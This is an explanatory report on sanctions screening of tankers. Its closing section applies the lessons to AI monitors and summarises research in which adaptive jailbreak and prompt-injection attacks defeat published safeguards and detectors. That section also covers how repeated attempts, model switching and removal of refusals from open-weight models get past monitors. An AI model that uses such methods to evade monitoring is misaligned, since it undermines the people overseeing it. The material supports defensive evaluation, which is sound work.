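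Under the edit-distance formula used earlier for ship names, these two names score 40 out of 100 if capitalisation counts, 70 if it is ignored, and 100 if full stops are ignored too. Apple's software may have worked differently, but a simple clean-up of the text would have made the names identical.

Apple had other information that could have exposed the match. Its records contained the address on OFAC's list. They also contained the name of the company's owner, whom OFAC had listed too, but in an "account administrator" field that the software didn't check, according to a legal analysis on JD Supra. Apple found SIS only in February 2017, after improving the software, and self-reported the case to OFAC, according to Compliance Week.

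By then SIS had transferred and sold apps to two other developers. That may have been an attempt to evade the sanctions, but Apple's error caused the original miss. SIS had signed up with Apple in 2008, so it can't have chosen the format of its name to avoid matching a sanctions listing made seven years later.

*Report on Supply Chain Compliance* (2020) compares Apple's case with that of Cobham Holdings, a defence supplier that also screened a customer and found no match. The customer was Almaz Antey Telecom, majority-owned by the sanctioned Russian arms maker Almaz-Antey. Cobham had set its software to find partial matches, but the software returned only entries that contained every word in the search, so the extra word "Telecom" caused it to miss the parent company. Cobham settled for $87,507 in November 2018.

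Amazon settled for $134,523 in July 2020. Its software had failed to flag orders to "Yalta, Krimea", although the United States had banned most trade with Crimea. In several hundred other cases, the software missed the names and addresses of sanctioned people even though they were spelled correctly.

Britain's Financial Conduct Authority imposed the largest of the four penalties, fining Starling Bank about £29 million in October 2024. The bank had discovered in January 2023 that its software had been checking customers against only a fraction of the UK sanctions list since 2017. The fine also covered accounts that Starling had opened for high-risk customers after agreeing not to, so only part of the £29 million was for the screening failure.

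All four cases resulted from the firms' own errors, and none involved a ship. When investigators expose a disguised tanker, governments tend to sanction the ship and its owners, as OFAC did with 43 tankers in the Protean Fleet. The penalty cases are therefore good evidence that ordinary software faults can go unnoticed for years, but they provide almost no evidence of how often evaders get past the software.

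### An insurance claim that nobody can pay

A missed cargo can also cause a loss years later, even if no penalty is imposed. Iran's Revolutionary Guard seized the supertanker Niovi in May 2023, and its owners claimed $43.75 million on their war-risk insurance. The insurers accepted that the policy covered the seizure. But the policy barred any payment that would expose them to sanctions, and a UK court found that a cargo the ship had loaded in 2020 was Iranian.

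The insurers still owe the money but can't pay it while the sanctions apply, according to FleetLeaks' *UK Court Rules War Risks Insurers Must Pay Supertanker Claim* (2026), a repost from Insurance Business. The owners can't use the money, and the insurers' debt has no end date. A shipowner therefore has a financial reason to find out where a cargo came from, even if no regulator asks.

### How much oil money gets through

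When screening misses a shipment, the cost to the government that imposed the sanctions is the extra money that reaches the target, which is usually less than the value of the cargo. For example, 800,000 barrels of Russian crude sold at $110 a barrel, roughly the price in mid-September 2026, are worth $88 million. The EU's price cap would have allowed a sale at $44.10 a barrel, so the extra money is about $53 million.

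Even $53 million may overstate what a flag would have prevented. If a Western insurer turns the ship away, the seller can use a Russian insurer and find a less cautious buyer. If that buyer demands a discount of $5 a barrel, the flag costs Russia $4 million. For Iranian oil, which US sanctions aim to keep off the market altogether, the whole $88 million would count as prevented if no other buyer would take the oil.

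A single screening flag can matter more if it deters other operators. But many buyers evidently don't mind a flag, since listed ships already carry much of Russia's oil.

### The wreck of the Caroline Bezengi

The Caroline Bezengi, a 274-metre tanker built in 2001, was taking Russian crude to India when it reported trouble off Yemen on 8 June 2026. Maritime security sources told Reuters there appeared to have been a blast on board, and nobody has claimed an attack. The crew abandoned ship three days later, according to *Who pays for a shadow fleet oil spill?* (Gehrke, 2026), a commentary for Fortune. On 30 June the tanker ran aground on an island in an Omani marine reserve where endangered humpback whales live.

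Oman measured the oil slick at about 390 square kilometres on 10 August, according to *Oman Says Massive Oil Spill from Grounded Shadow Fleet Tanker* (2026), a Reuters report carried by gCaptain. Two days later, oil had reached the mainland, and John Amos, a spill specialist who examined satellite images, put the slick at more than 2,000 square kilometres, according to *Oil Spill From Sanctioned Tanker Reaches Oman Coastline* (2026), a Reuters report carried by MarineLink. The two figures come from different observers, so the difference doesn't measure how fast the oil spread. Reuters put the cargo at close to a million barrels in the first report and 800,000 in the second.

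Oman had no obvious party to bill for the wreck. The registered owner, a Marshall Islands company with an address in Shanghai, had been dissolved in February, according to Gehrke. Cameroon, whose flag the ship claimed, removed the ship from its register in June. Sellers (2026) reported in *A sanctioned tanker is rotting off Oman's coast* that the owner ignored Omani orders to remove the wreck and that Oman was largely covering the cost. Dimitris Maniatis, who runs the maritime risk firm Marisks, estimated that the clean-up alone could cost $200 million to $500 million.

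A Russian insurer may be paying part of the bill. Sellers (2026), in *A sanctioned Russian insurer has quietly emerged behind the salvage*, relays a Lloyd's List report that AlfaStrakhovanie was funding the response. The EU and the UK had correctly identified the company as an insurer of Russian oil and sanctioned it, so the salvage firms needed waivers before they could take its money, which added a step in an emergency. Two weeks after that report, however, Gehrke wrote that no insurer would pay.

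The Maritime Executive's *Ambrey Takes On Salvage of Wrecked Tanker off Oman* suggests that selling the remaining cargo could raise about $50 million, a quarter of the lowest clean-up estimate. The ship was still on the rocks on 8 October and salvage was apparently continuing, according to FleetLeaks' *Salvage Efforts Continue at Oman's "Shadow Fleet" Tanker Wreck* (2026).

Governments set up an international fund to compensate countries for tanker spills when the shipowner can't. The fund can pay up to about $279 million per incident, but it told Reuters that it would not cover this clean-up because the incident was being treated as an act of war. Gehrke points out that the fund would have to prove in court that it was an act of war, and that Oman has three years to take the fund to court.

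### Would proper insurance have helped?

FleetLeaks' *Shadow Tankers Rise* (2026), a repost of an opinion article from Ship & Bunker, argues that a mainstream insurer would have sent help immediately and made sure local people received compensation. The claim about immediate help is more convincing. The tanker drifted for 22 days between the explosion and the grounding, and The Maritime Executive reports that nobody made an effective attempt to tow it. An insurer facing a bill of hundreds of millions of dollars would have had a strong reason to hire a tug.

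Compensation is less certain. The fund's exception for acts of war applies whether or not the ship was insured, and the convention that makes shipowners liable for spills has a similar exception. If a mine did cause the explosion, Oman might have struggled to recover its costs even from a well-insured owner.

The Caroline Bezengi was also probably not a false negative. Reuters lists EU, UK, Canadian, Swiss and Ukrainian sanctions on the ship, so any firm that checked those lists should have found it. The companies that served it either didn't check or served it despite the sanctions. The spill is better evidence of what a coastal state can lose when a ship sails without reliable insurance. A forged certificate that passes a check can also let a ship do this.

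Such certificates are hard to check from shore. Between 2024 and mid-2025, Estonia and Finland radioed more than 2,000 tankers to ask for proof of insurance, according to Gehrke. More than nine in ten produced a certificate, so a rule that required only a certificate would have cleared them. About a third of the certificates came from sanctioned Russian insurers or insurers linked to Russia. No government has published how many of the certificates were genuine.

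### When a flag is worth its cost

Screeners can't avoid both false positives and false negatives, so they need a way to decide how much suspicion justifies a flag. Let p be the probability that a voyage is evasive, C_FP the cost of a false positive, and C_FN the cost of a false negative.

- Flagging the voyage is a mistake if it is lawful, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP.
- Clearing the voyage is a mistake if it is evasive, so the expected cost is p × C_FN.

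Flagging is cheaper when p × C_FN is greater than (1 − p) × C_FP. Rearranging gives the rule:

flag when p > C_FP ÷ (C_FP + C_FN)

In this invented example, a false positive costs $5,000 in analysts' time and minor delays, and a missed voyage costs everyone affected a total of $95,000. The screener should flag any voyage with a probability of evasion above 5,000 ÷ (5,000 + 95,000), or 5%. A voyage with a 6% chance of evasion is very likely lawful, but flagging it is still worthwhile because a miss costs 19 times as much as a false positive.

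The firm's threshold may be very different. If the penalty for a miss is $1 million but the firm thinks it has only a 0.5% chance of paying it, it expects a miss to cost $5,000 on average. Its threshold is then 50%, so it clears voyages with an estimated risk between 5% and 50%, which the public would want flagged. To lower the firm's threshold to 5%, the government would have to raise the penalty to $19 million or the chance of paying it to 9.5%. Holding the firm liable regardless of fault helps only if misses are discovered.

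The rule also gives different thresholds for different actions. Asking for documents might cost $5,000, while holding a tanker in port for two days might cost $120,000. If a miss costs $95,000 in both cases, the screener should ask for documents when the probability of evasion reaches 5%, but hold the ship only when it reaches about 56%. Refusing service on every flag therefore wastes much of the software's benefit.

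### Why a failing detector can look normal

The rule works only if p is accurate. An evader who learns what the software flags can lower a ship's score without making the voyage any more lawful, and the number of alerts may hardly change.

The next example, also invented, has 100,000 voyages, of which 1,000 are evasive. The software wrongly flags 5% of lawful voyages. Its recall is 90% at first, then falls to 40% as evaders adapt. The last column shows what would happen if the software kept working and more than half of the evaders gave up.

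| | At first | Evaders adapt | Evaders give up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evasive voyages | 1,000 | 1,000 | 444 |
| Recall | 90% | 40% | 90% |
| Evasive voyages flagged | 900 | 400 | 400 |
| Lawful voyages flagged | 4,950 | 4,950 | 4,978 |
| Total alerts | 5,850 | 5,350 | 5,378 |
| Evasive voyages missed | 100 | 600 | 44 |

When evaders adapt, misses increase sixfold but alerts fall by less than 9%, because lawful ships produce most of the alerts and their behaviour hasn't changed. A small increase in false positives could hide even this drop. If bad weather or GPS interference raised the false-positive rate from 5% to 5.5%, the software would produce another 495 alerts, bringing the total to 5,845, close to what it was before evaders adapted.

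A manager who also tracks confirmed cases would notice the fall from 900 to 400. But the last two columns differ mainly in the number of misses, so the manager couldn't tell from the alerts whether the software had failed or had deterred evaders. The second explanation makes the firm and its software vendor look better.

Checking a random sample of cleared voyages against independent evidence would show whether the software had failed or the evaders had given up. A sample of 1,000 would contain about six evasive voyages in the first case and probably none in the second.

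At $95,000 each, the misses cost the firm $9.5 million before evaders adapt and $57 million after. False positives on lawful ships cost about $25 million in both cases, so they cost more in total than the misses until evaders adapt.

### What false positives cost

Each false positive does far less harm than a missed shipment, but there are many more of them. If an analyst takes 20 minutes to review each alert, reviewing the 4,950 lawful voyages in the example takes 1,650 hours. A shipowner may lose a charter while waiting for an answer, and a trader may not get paid. The coal trader whom JPMorgan Chase refused to pay had to take its case to Singapore's Court of Appeal.

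A flood of false alarms can also cause misses. At 90% recall, analysts in the example see between five and six false alarms for every real case. At 40% recall, they see more than 12, and may start to close alerts with less care. If tired reviewers recognise only half of the evasive voyages in front of them, each flag prevents half as much harm, and the threshold in the rule becomes:

C_FP ÷ (C_FP + ½ × C_FN) = 5,000 ÷ 52,500, or about 9.5%

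The firm should then flag fewer voyages, since extra alerts that analysts can't use only tire them further. Better software can reduce the number of alerts, as language models did in the Federal Reserve's name-matching test, but this is an improvement only if recall doesn't fall.

Strict rules can also push ships out of the mainstream system. In 2024 the International Group of P&I Clubs said the price cap on Russian oil was unenforceable and drove ships into the shadow fleet, according to a Reuters investigation carried by The Moscow Times (2024). The Group's members lose business when ships leave, so they have an interest in making this argument. Still, if screening wrongly flags a lawful ship and it can't get mainstream cover, it may sail with a doubtful insurance certificate, and a coastal state would then bear the risk.

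### Why penalties undercount misses

A regulator can penalise a firm for dealing with a sanctioned party only after someone discovers the deal. Apple discovered its own mistake because it got better software, and then reported the mistake. A firm that had kept the old software might still be paying SIS and have a clean record. Penalties can therefore make firms that look for their mistakes seem less compliant than firms that don't.

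Discovery also takes time. Apple settled nearly five years after the missed match, and the Financial Conduct Authority fined Starling about seven years after the bank's software began checking the wrong list. Penalties published in any one year therefore mostly concern older software and evasion methods.

Many discovered cases never lead to a penalty. OFAC can close a case with a private warning letter, and a firm deceived by a good forgery has a strong argument for leniency. The price cap rules protect a Western insurer that relied in good faith on a customer's statement that the oil was sold below the limit. Reuters found five Western companies insuring ten tankers that sailed from Russia to Asia in 2024, all with such statements. On one insurer's form, customers gave the ship's name, the ports and the dates, and declared that the shipment complied with the cap, according to Daily Sabah's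 version of the story. The insurer's file would look complete even if the declaration was false.

OFAC can sanction other firms, such as a Russian insurer or a shell company in Shanghai, but it can't easily make them pay a fine.

A penalty count can reveal little about how many voyages screening missed, as a hypothetical case shows. If investigators discovered 5% of the 600 missed voyages in the earlier example, and one in ten of those led to a penalty, there would be three penalties. If screening missed only 100 voyages but better investigators discovered 20% of them, the same penalty rate would produce two. Misses would have fallen by 83%, but penalties by only 33%.

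The undercount is probably worse for evasion than for software faults. An investigator could prove Apple's mistake using only existing records, namely Apple's customer records and OFAC's list. To prove that a bank had cleared a laundered tanker, an investigator would first have to discover that the ship wasn't the one named in the bank's file. C4ADS managed to do that for only a handful of ships.

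## What the shipping evidence implies for AI monitors

An AI monitor is an AI system that checks inputs, outputs or actions and flags those that break a rule. A bank might use one to spot fraudulent payments, and an AI company might use one to stop customers from getting help with a weapon. Some users try to get past these monitors and can learn from each refusal, much as tanker operators learn from losing a flag registration. Similar problems arise when a monitor checks another AI system instead of a person.

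Most published tests of this kind cover safeguards on language models and involve two sorts of attack. In a jailbreak, a user tries to get an answer the developer has forbidden. In a prompt injection, someone plants instructions in a web page or other material the model will read, to make the model act against its user's wishes.

### False data and attacks on a model

An evader can beat a learned detector by giving it false data. If a tanker broadcasts the identity of a scrapped ship, the software may process that identity correctly and still clear the wrong ship. An evader can also exploit a weakness in the model itself, using an input that a person would find suspicious but the model gets wrong. In Reifschneider's tests, for example, printed patterns hid boats from image-recognition software.

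Nearly all documented evasion at sea relies on false data or on a registry that accepted false papers. The Kingsway's operators needed no knowledge of machine learning to get a clean IMO number, which would also have fooled a clerk checking a printed list. Researchers have attacked ship-recognition models in experiments, including the studies of photographs and radar images that Reifschneider cites, but no published investigation shows a smuggler doing so.

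The closest case is the Iraqi port of Khor al Zubair. Lloyd's List Intelligence, which sells screening, estimates that tankers probably faked nearly half of the voyages that AIS showed to the port in the first half of 2025. Its *A guide to spoofing spotting* reports that on 11 April that year, AIS showed four gas carriers there while a satellite image showed only one. The false tracks looked like ordinary voyages, so a model trained on ordinary voyages would probably have passed them. But they would also have misled a human analyst who looked at one track at a time, so they don't show that anyone was targeting a model.

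Screening companies could supply some of the missing evidence, but they seldom publish error rates. Spriggs (2026), in *Unmasking the Deception*, describes Lloyd's List Intelligence's detector for false positions, which combines fixed rules with machine learning and raises a flag only when several models agree. Spriggs says this greatly reduces false positives but gives no figures for false positives or misses. Requiring agreement should increase misses. If two models each catch 80% of false tracks and err independently, they catch 64% when both must agree and 96% when either is enough.

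Academic work has a different gap, which is testing against deliberate evasion. *Geometry-Informed Maritime Anomaly Detection Using Probabilistic Roadmaps* (Oliva, Tomei and Setola, 2026) describes a detector for the Baltic that was trained on artificial anomalies because labelled real ones are scarce. Given one anomalous track and one normal one, it would rate the anomalous track as more suspicious about 84% of the time, but nobody in the test was trying to fool it.

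The shipping record is good evidence about which data people falsify. It is weak evidence about which models withstand attack, so that question has to be answered with research on machine-learning security.

### Claim: accuracy on past cases doesn't predict accuracy after people adapt

Machine learning normally assumes that new cases will resemble the training data. Hardt and colleagues point out that this assumption can fail once people change their behaviour to suit the classifier. The shipping evidence supports this claim only indirectly, because nobody has published miss rates for the same screening system before and after operators adapted to it.

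Security researchers measure the effect with adaptive evaluation, in which the attacker knows how the defence works and revises the attack to beat it. A static evaluation uses a fixed list of known attacks. Adaptive tests differ in how much the attacker knows. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026), which covers AI systems that browse the web, the adaptive attacker knows the defence's inputs and decision rules but not the model's weights, and gets up to ten rounds of attempts.

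The idea comes from cryptography, where designers have assumed since the 19th century that the enemy knows the system. Machine-learning researchers learned the same lesson from image classifiers. After finding that small changes to a picture could make a classifier mislabel it, they published many defences, but others regularly broke them with variations on simple, known attacks. In 2017, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner bypassed ten methods of detecting altered images. After many such failures, researchers came to regard a defence as unproven until someone had tested it with attacks designed for it.

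*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports that many developers of language model safeguards had returned to testing them against fixed lists of attacks. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences with adaptive attacks. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Four of the 12 were stand-alone detectors, the closest match to an AI monitor. The attacks beat three of these more than 90% of the time and the fourth 71% of the time.

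The table combines some of these results with figures from *Proprietary Problems*, by Cisco, which sells AI security products. *Proprietary Problems* compares single-message attacks with attacks that continue over several messages. The longer attacks can respond to the model's answers, but they aren't necessarily designed around a particular defence, so they are a milder test.

| System | Success of fixed or single-message attacks | Success of adaptive or repeated attacks | Tested by |
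|---|---|---|---|
| Two defences based on added instructions | As low as 1% | Above 95% | Nasr and colleagues |
| MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist injections | 2% | 96% | Nasr and colleagues |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.2% | 11.2% | Cisco |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% | Cisco |

The two models in Cisco's rows look almost equally safe on single messages, but GPT-5.4 was more than twice as easy to break as the other when the attacker kept going. Three Amazon models in the same study did better against repeated attacks than against single messages. Single-message tests can therefore overstate or understate how well a model resists repeated attacks, although the largest errors come from defences that looked nearly perfect.

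The figures from Nasr and colleagues are close to a worst case. Their attackers had plenty of computing power, and the automated attack on the detectors received a confidence score after each attempt, which an ordinary user wouldn't see. But the team also ran a competition in which more than 500 people, with less information, still succeeded in every scenario studied. The researchers think detectors remain useful against unsophisticated attackers.

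Some defences seem to withstand adaptive attacks. *From Pixels to Trajectory* (Gao, Peng and colleagues, 2025) reports that its detector catches more than 97% of manipulated inputs while rejecting 1% of ordinary ones, and that it remains effective against adaptive attacks. The researchers designed those attacks themselves, so an outside team might find stronger ones. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) found that one defence for image-recognition software held up well against adaptive attacks while another failed easily. It attributes the difference to the stronger defence's complex model, which makes attacks hard to optimise. A better method of searching for attacks could remove that protection.

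Adaptive testing is still not routine in public comparisons. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future*, published on 1 December 2026, introduced a safety index that covers common attack techniques and leaves more sophisticated ones to later versions.

### Claim: signals that the monitored party controls are weak evidence

Operators have falsified every important item that a ship declares about itself, so these declarations are weak evidence of innocence. They can still be strong evidence of guilt, because people who falsify data make mistakes, such as the Protean Fleet's shared phone numbers. An AI monitor can treat a user's statements in the same way. Anyone can claim to be a chemistry teacher, so that claim should count for little, but an admission of harmful intent should count for a lot.

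A monitor also can't ignore the text an attacker supplies, since that text is what it has to judge. A bank can buy a satellite image instead of trusting AIS, but a monitor often has no substitute for reading a user's request.

### Claim: independent signals that are costly to fake hold up better

A signal helps only if it is independent on the question being checked. A satellite image can expose a ship's false position, as it did at Khor al Zubair, but not a laundered identity. The maritime sensor-fusion tests had a similar limit when several false contacts appeared at once.

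Adding detectors may not add independence either. Nasr and colleagues got past several detectors even when they were combined, probably because the detectors all read the same text and at least three of the four had learned from similar collections of known attacks. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) argues that the defences that still work after attackers adapt tend to use something the attacker can't easily change, such as a record of where a text came from.

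*Composable Trust for Language Models* (2026) provides some direct evidence for that view. It describes a system designed so that untrusted text cannot authorise an action, however persuasive the text is. In a test with 30 scenarios, no adaptive attacker authorised an action, including one with full inside knowledge. The test was small. This kind of protection suits systems that take actions, such as sending payments, but it doesn't help when the answer itself is harmful.

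The best way to detect harmful answers may be to watch for a feature that the attacker needs. Just as a smuggler has to load oil somewhere, a person who wants dangerous instructions has to receive them in a usable form. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic changed its monitors for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons on this principle. The older system judged requests and answers separately, and testers found weaknesses in that design. The new system judges each answer together with the request that produced it.

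Testers found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 queries to the old system and two in 226,000 queries to an early version of the new one, less than half the rate. These counts are too small to establish whether the new system is stronger. If both systems were equally strong, a result at least this favourable to the new one would occur about a quarter of the time.

The same study shows that disguise can make a model less useful to the attacker. Two attacks on the older design reduced a model's score on difficult science questions from 74% to 32% with the first and 49% with the second. Each question had four options, so guessing would score 25%. An attacker who got through with the first method would have received advice from a much less capable model. But the gap between the two attacks suggests that someone could find a method that reduces capability less.

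### Claim: a quiet alert log isn't proof of safety

Starling Bank ran faulty software for years before noticing the fault. In the earlier hypothetical example, the number of alerts hardly changed as misses rose.

Flag rates for AI monitors are similarly ambiguous. Anthropic's final system flagged 0.05% of exchanges in real traffic, compared with 0.38% for the original version. A lower rate is good for ordinary customers, but a monitor that flagged nothing would have the lowest rate possible, so the figure is useful only alongside a test of what the monitor misses. Cunningham and colleagues report such a test, in which people spent more than 1,700 hours attacking the system without finding a universal jailbreak, meaning an attack that works on most forbidden questions in a subject. Expert testers outside the main programme did find universal jailbreaks in an intermediate version, with much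 effort and automated tools.

Checking a random sample of cleared cases is harder in AI monitoring than in sanctions screening if harmful exchanges are much rarer than evasive voyages. If one in 100,000 cleared exchanges is harmful, a reviewer would have to read about 300,000 of them to have a 95% chance of finding a harmful one.

The owner of an AI monitor has a cheaper option, which is to plant test cases. A company can send its own monitor thousands of forbidden requests and count how many get through, an approach similar to the use of mystery shoppers in Chile's fish markets. A port could hardly do the same, since it would have to hire a disguised tanker full of sanctioned oil. Planted tests still measure only the kinds of evasion the tester thought of. Nasr and colleagues make the general point that failing to break a defence in a test doesn't prove that nobody will break it.

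### Claim: penalising one tactic shifts people to another

The reflagging of 2026 is the best maritime evidence for this claim. Operators in the Russian trade gave up false flags when they could get Russia's, while those in the Iranian trade mostly kept them, so the claim seems to hold when evaders have a workable alternative. The evidence is weaker for the account in Windward's *The Dark Side of AIS*, in which pressure on ships that turned off AIS led operators to broadcast false positions.

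Users of AI systems can easily switch to another model by opening a different website. In July 2026, the research non-profit FAR.AI published *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, which estimates how much an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak with FAR.AI's tools. The technical report, *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), puts the cost at $58 for the weakest of four leading models and $278 for the next. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for the other two, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimates that finding one would cost more than $14,000.

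FAR.AI argues that a person refused by one model will probably try others, so the weakest model largely determines how safe everyone is. The price gap makes this plausible, but FAR.AI tested models and didn't track what real users do. The costs are also for a low-effort attacker, and FAR.AI says expertise increased successful attacks tenfold for some models.

Switching matters less when the alternative doesn't give evaders what they want. The UK government's AI Security Institute often found it much easier to get past safeguards on topics other than biological misuse (*Frontier AI Trends Report*). Someone who wants help with a biological weapon gains little from a weak safeguard on fraud, but could gain a lot from a different model with weak safeguards on biology.

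### How digital inputs differ from ships

Ships are few, expensive and slow to change, so an operator gets only a handful of chances to learn what a screener will accept. An attacker can rewrite a message in seconds. If a monitor catches a share d of attempts and each attempt is independent, the chance of getting through at least once in n attempts is:

1 − dⁿ

Against a monitor that catches 99% of attempts, an evader with five attempts has about a 5% chance of succeeding at least once, while one with 500 has a 99% chance. An evader who learns from each failure would do better, and one who keeps repeating the same mistake would do worse. The difference in the number of attempts favours the evader, so the shipping record probably understates how fast people can adapt to an AI monitor.

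Defenders also benefit when evasion attempts take few resources, because they can run the same tests before attackers do. The results are often more useful for measuring how much effort evasion takes than for showing whether it is possible. AISI has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested, but in two tests of leading models released six months apart, the time an expert needed to find one rose from ten minutes to more than seven hours.

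A ship that evades automated screening can still be boarded and seized. The tanker that US forces seized off Venezuela in December 2025 had reportedly been sailing under the flag of Guyana without permission, and Scientific American linked the case to the practice of broadcasting false positions. An AI company has no comparable physical check, and a user whose account it closes may open another. Closing accounts does limit the number of attempts, however. If the company closes an account after three flags, the attacker in the example has only a 3% chance of success per account, so the protection depends on how hard it is to get a new one.

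An AI company's monitor can withhold an answer before the user sees it, whereas investigators usually identify a disguised tanker after it has delivered the oil. The company loses this advantage with open-weight models, which users can download and run themselves. AISI notes that users can switch off any separate monitor on such a model and cheaply remove its trained refusals, and that the developer can't fix copies that users have already downloaded.

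Retraining speed mostly favours the monitor. The IMO number register took almost two years to reject the Twins Bull's false identity, while a company can update a monitor on its own servers for every user at once. It can also run the new version over stored records to find what the old one missed. Lloyd's List Intelligence says it reprocesses 24 months of ship data this way.

Fast updates have two drawbacks. A monitor that learns from confirmed cases learns mostly about evaders who were caught. Spriggs describes retraining on newly discovered false positions and client feedback, neither of which would include a deception that nobody noticed. Each update can also introduce new weaknesses, so the company has to repeat its adaptive tests on the new version, which attackers can start testing the day it is released.
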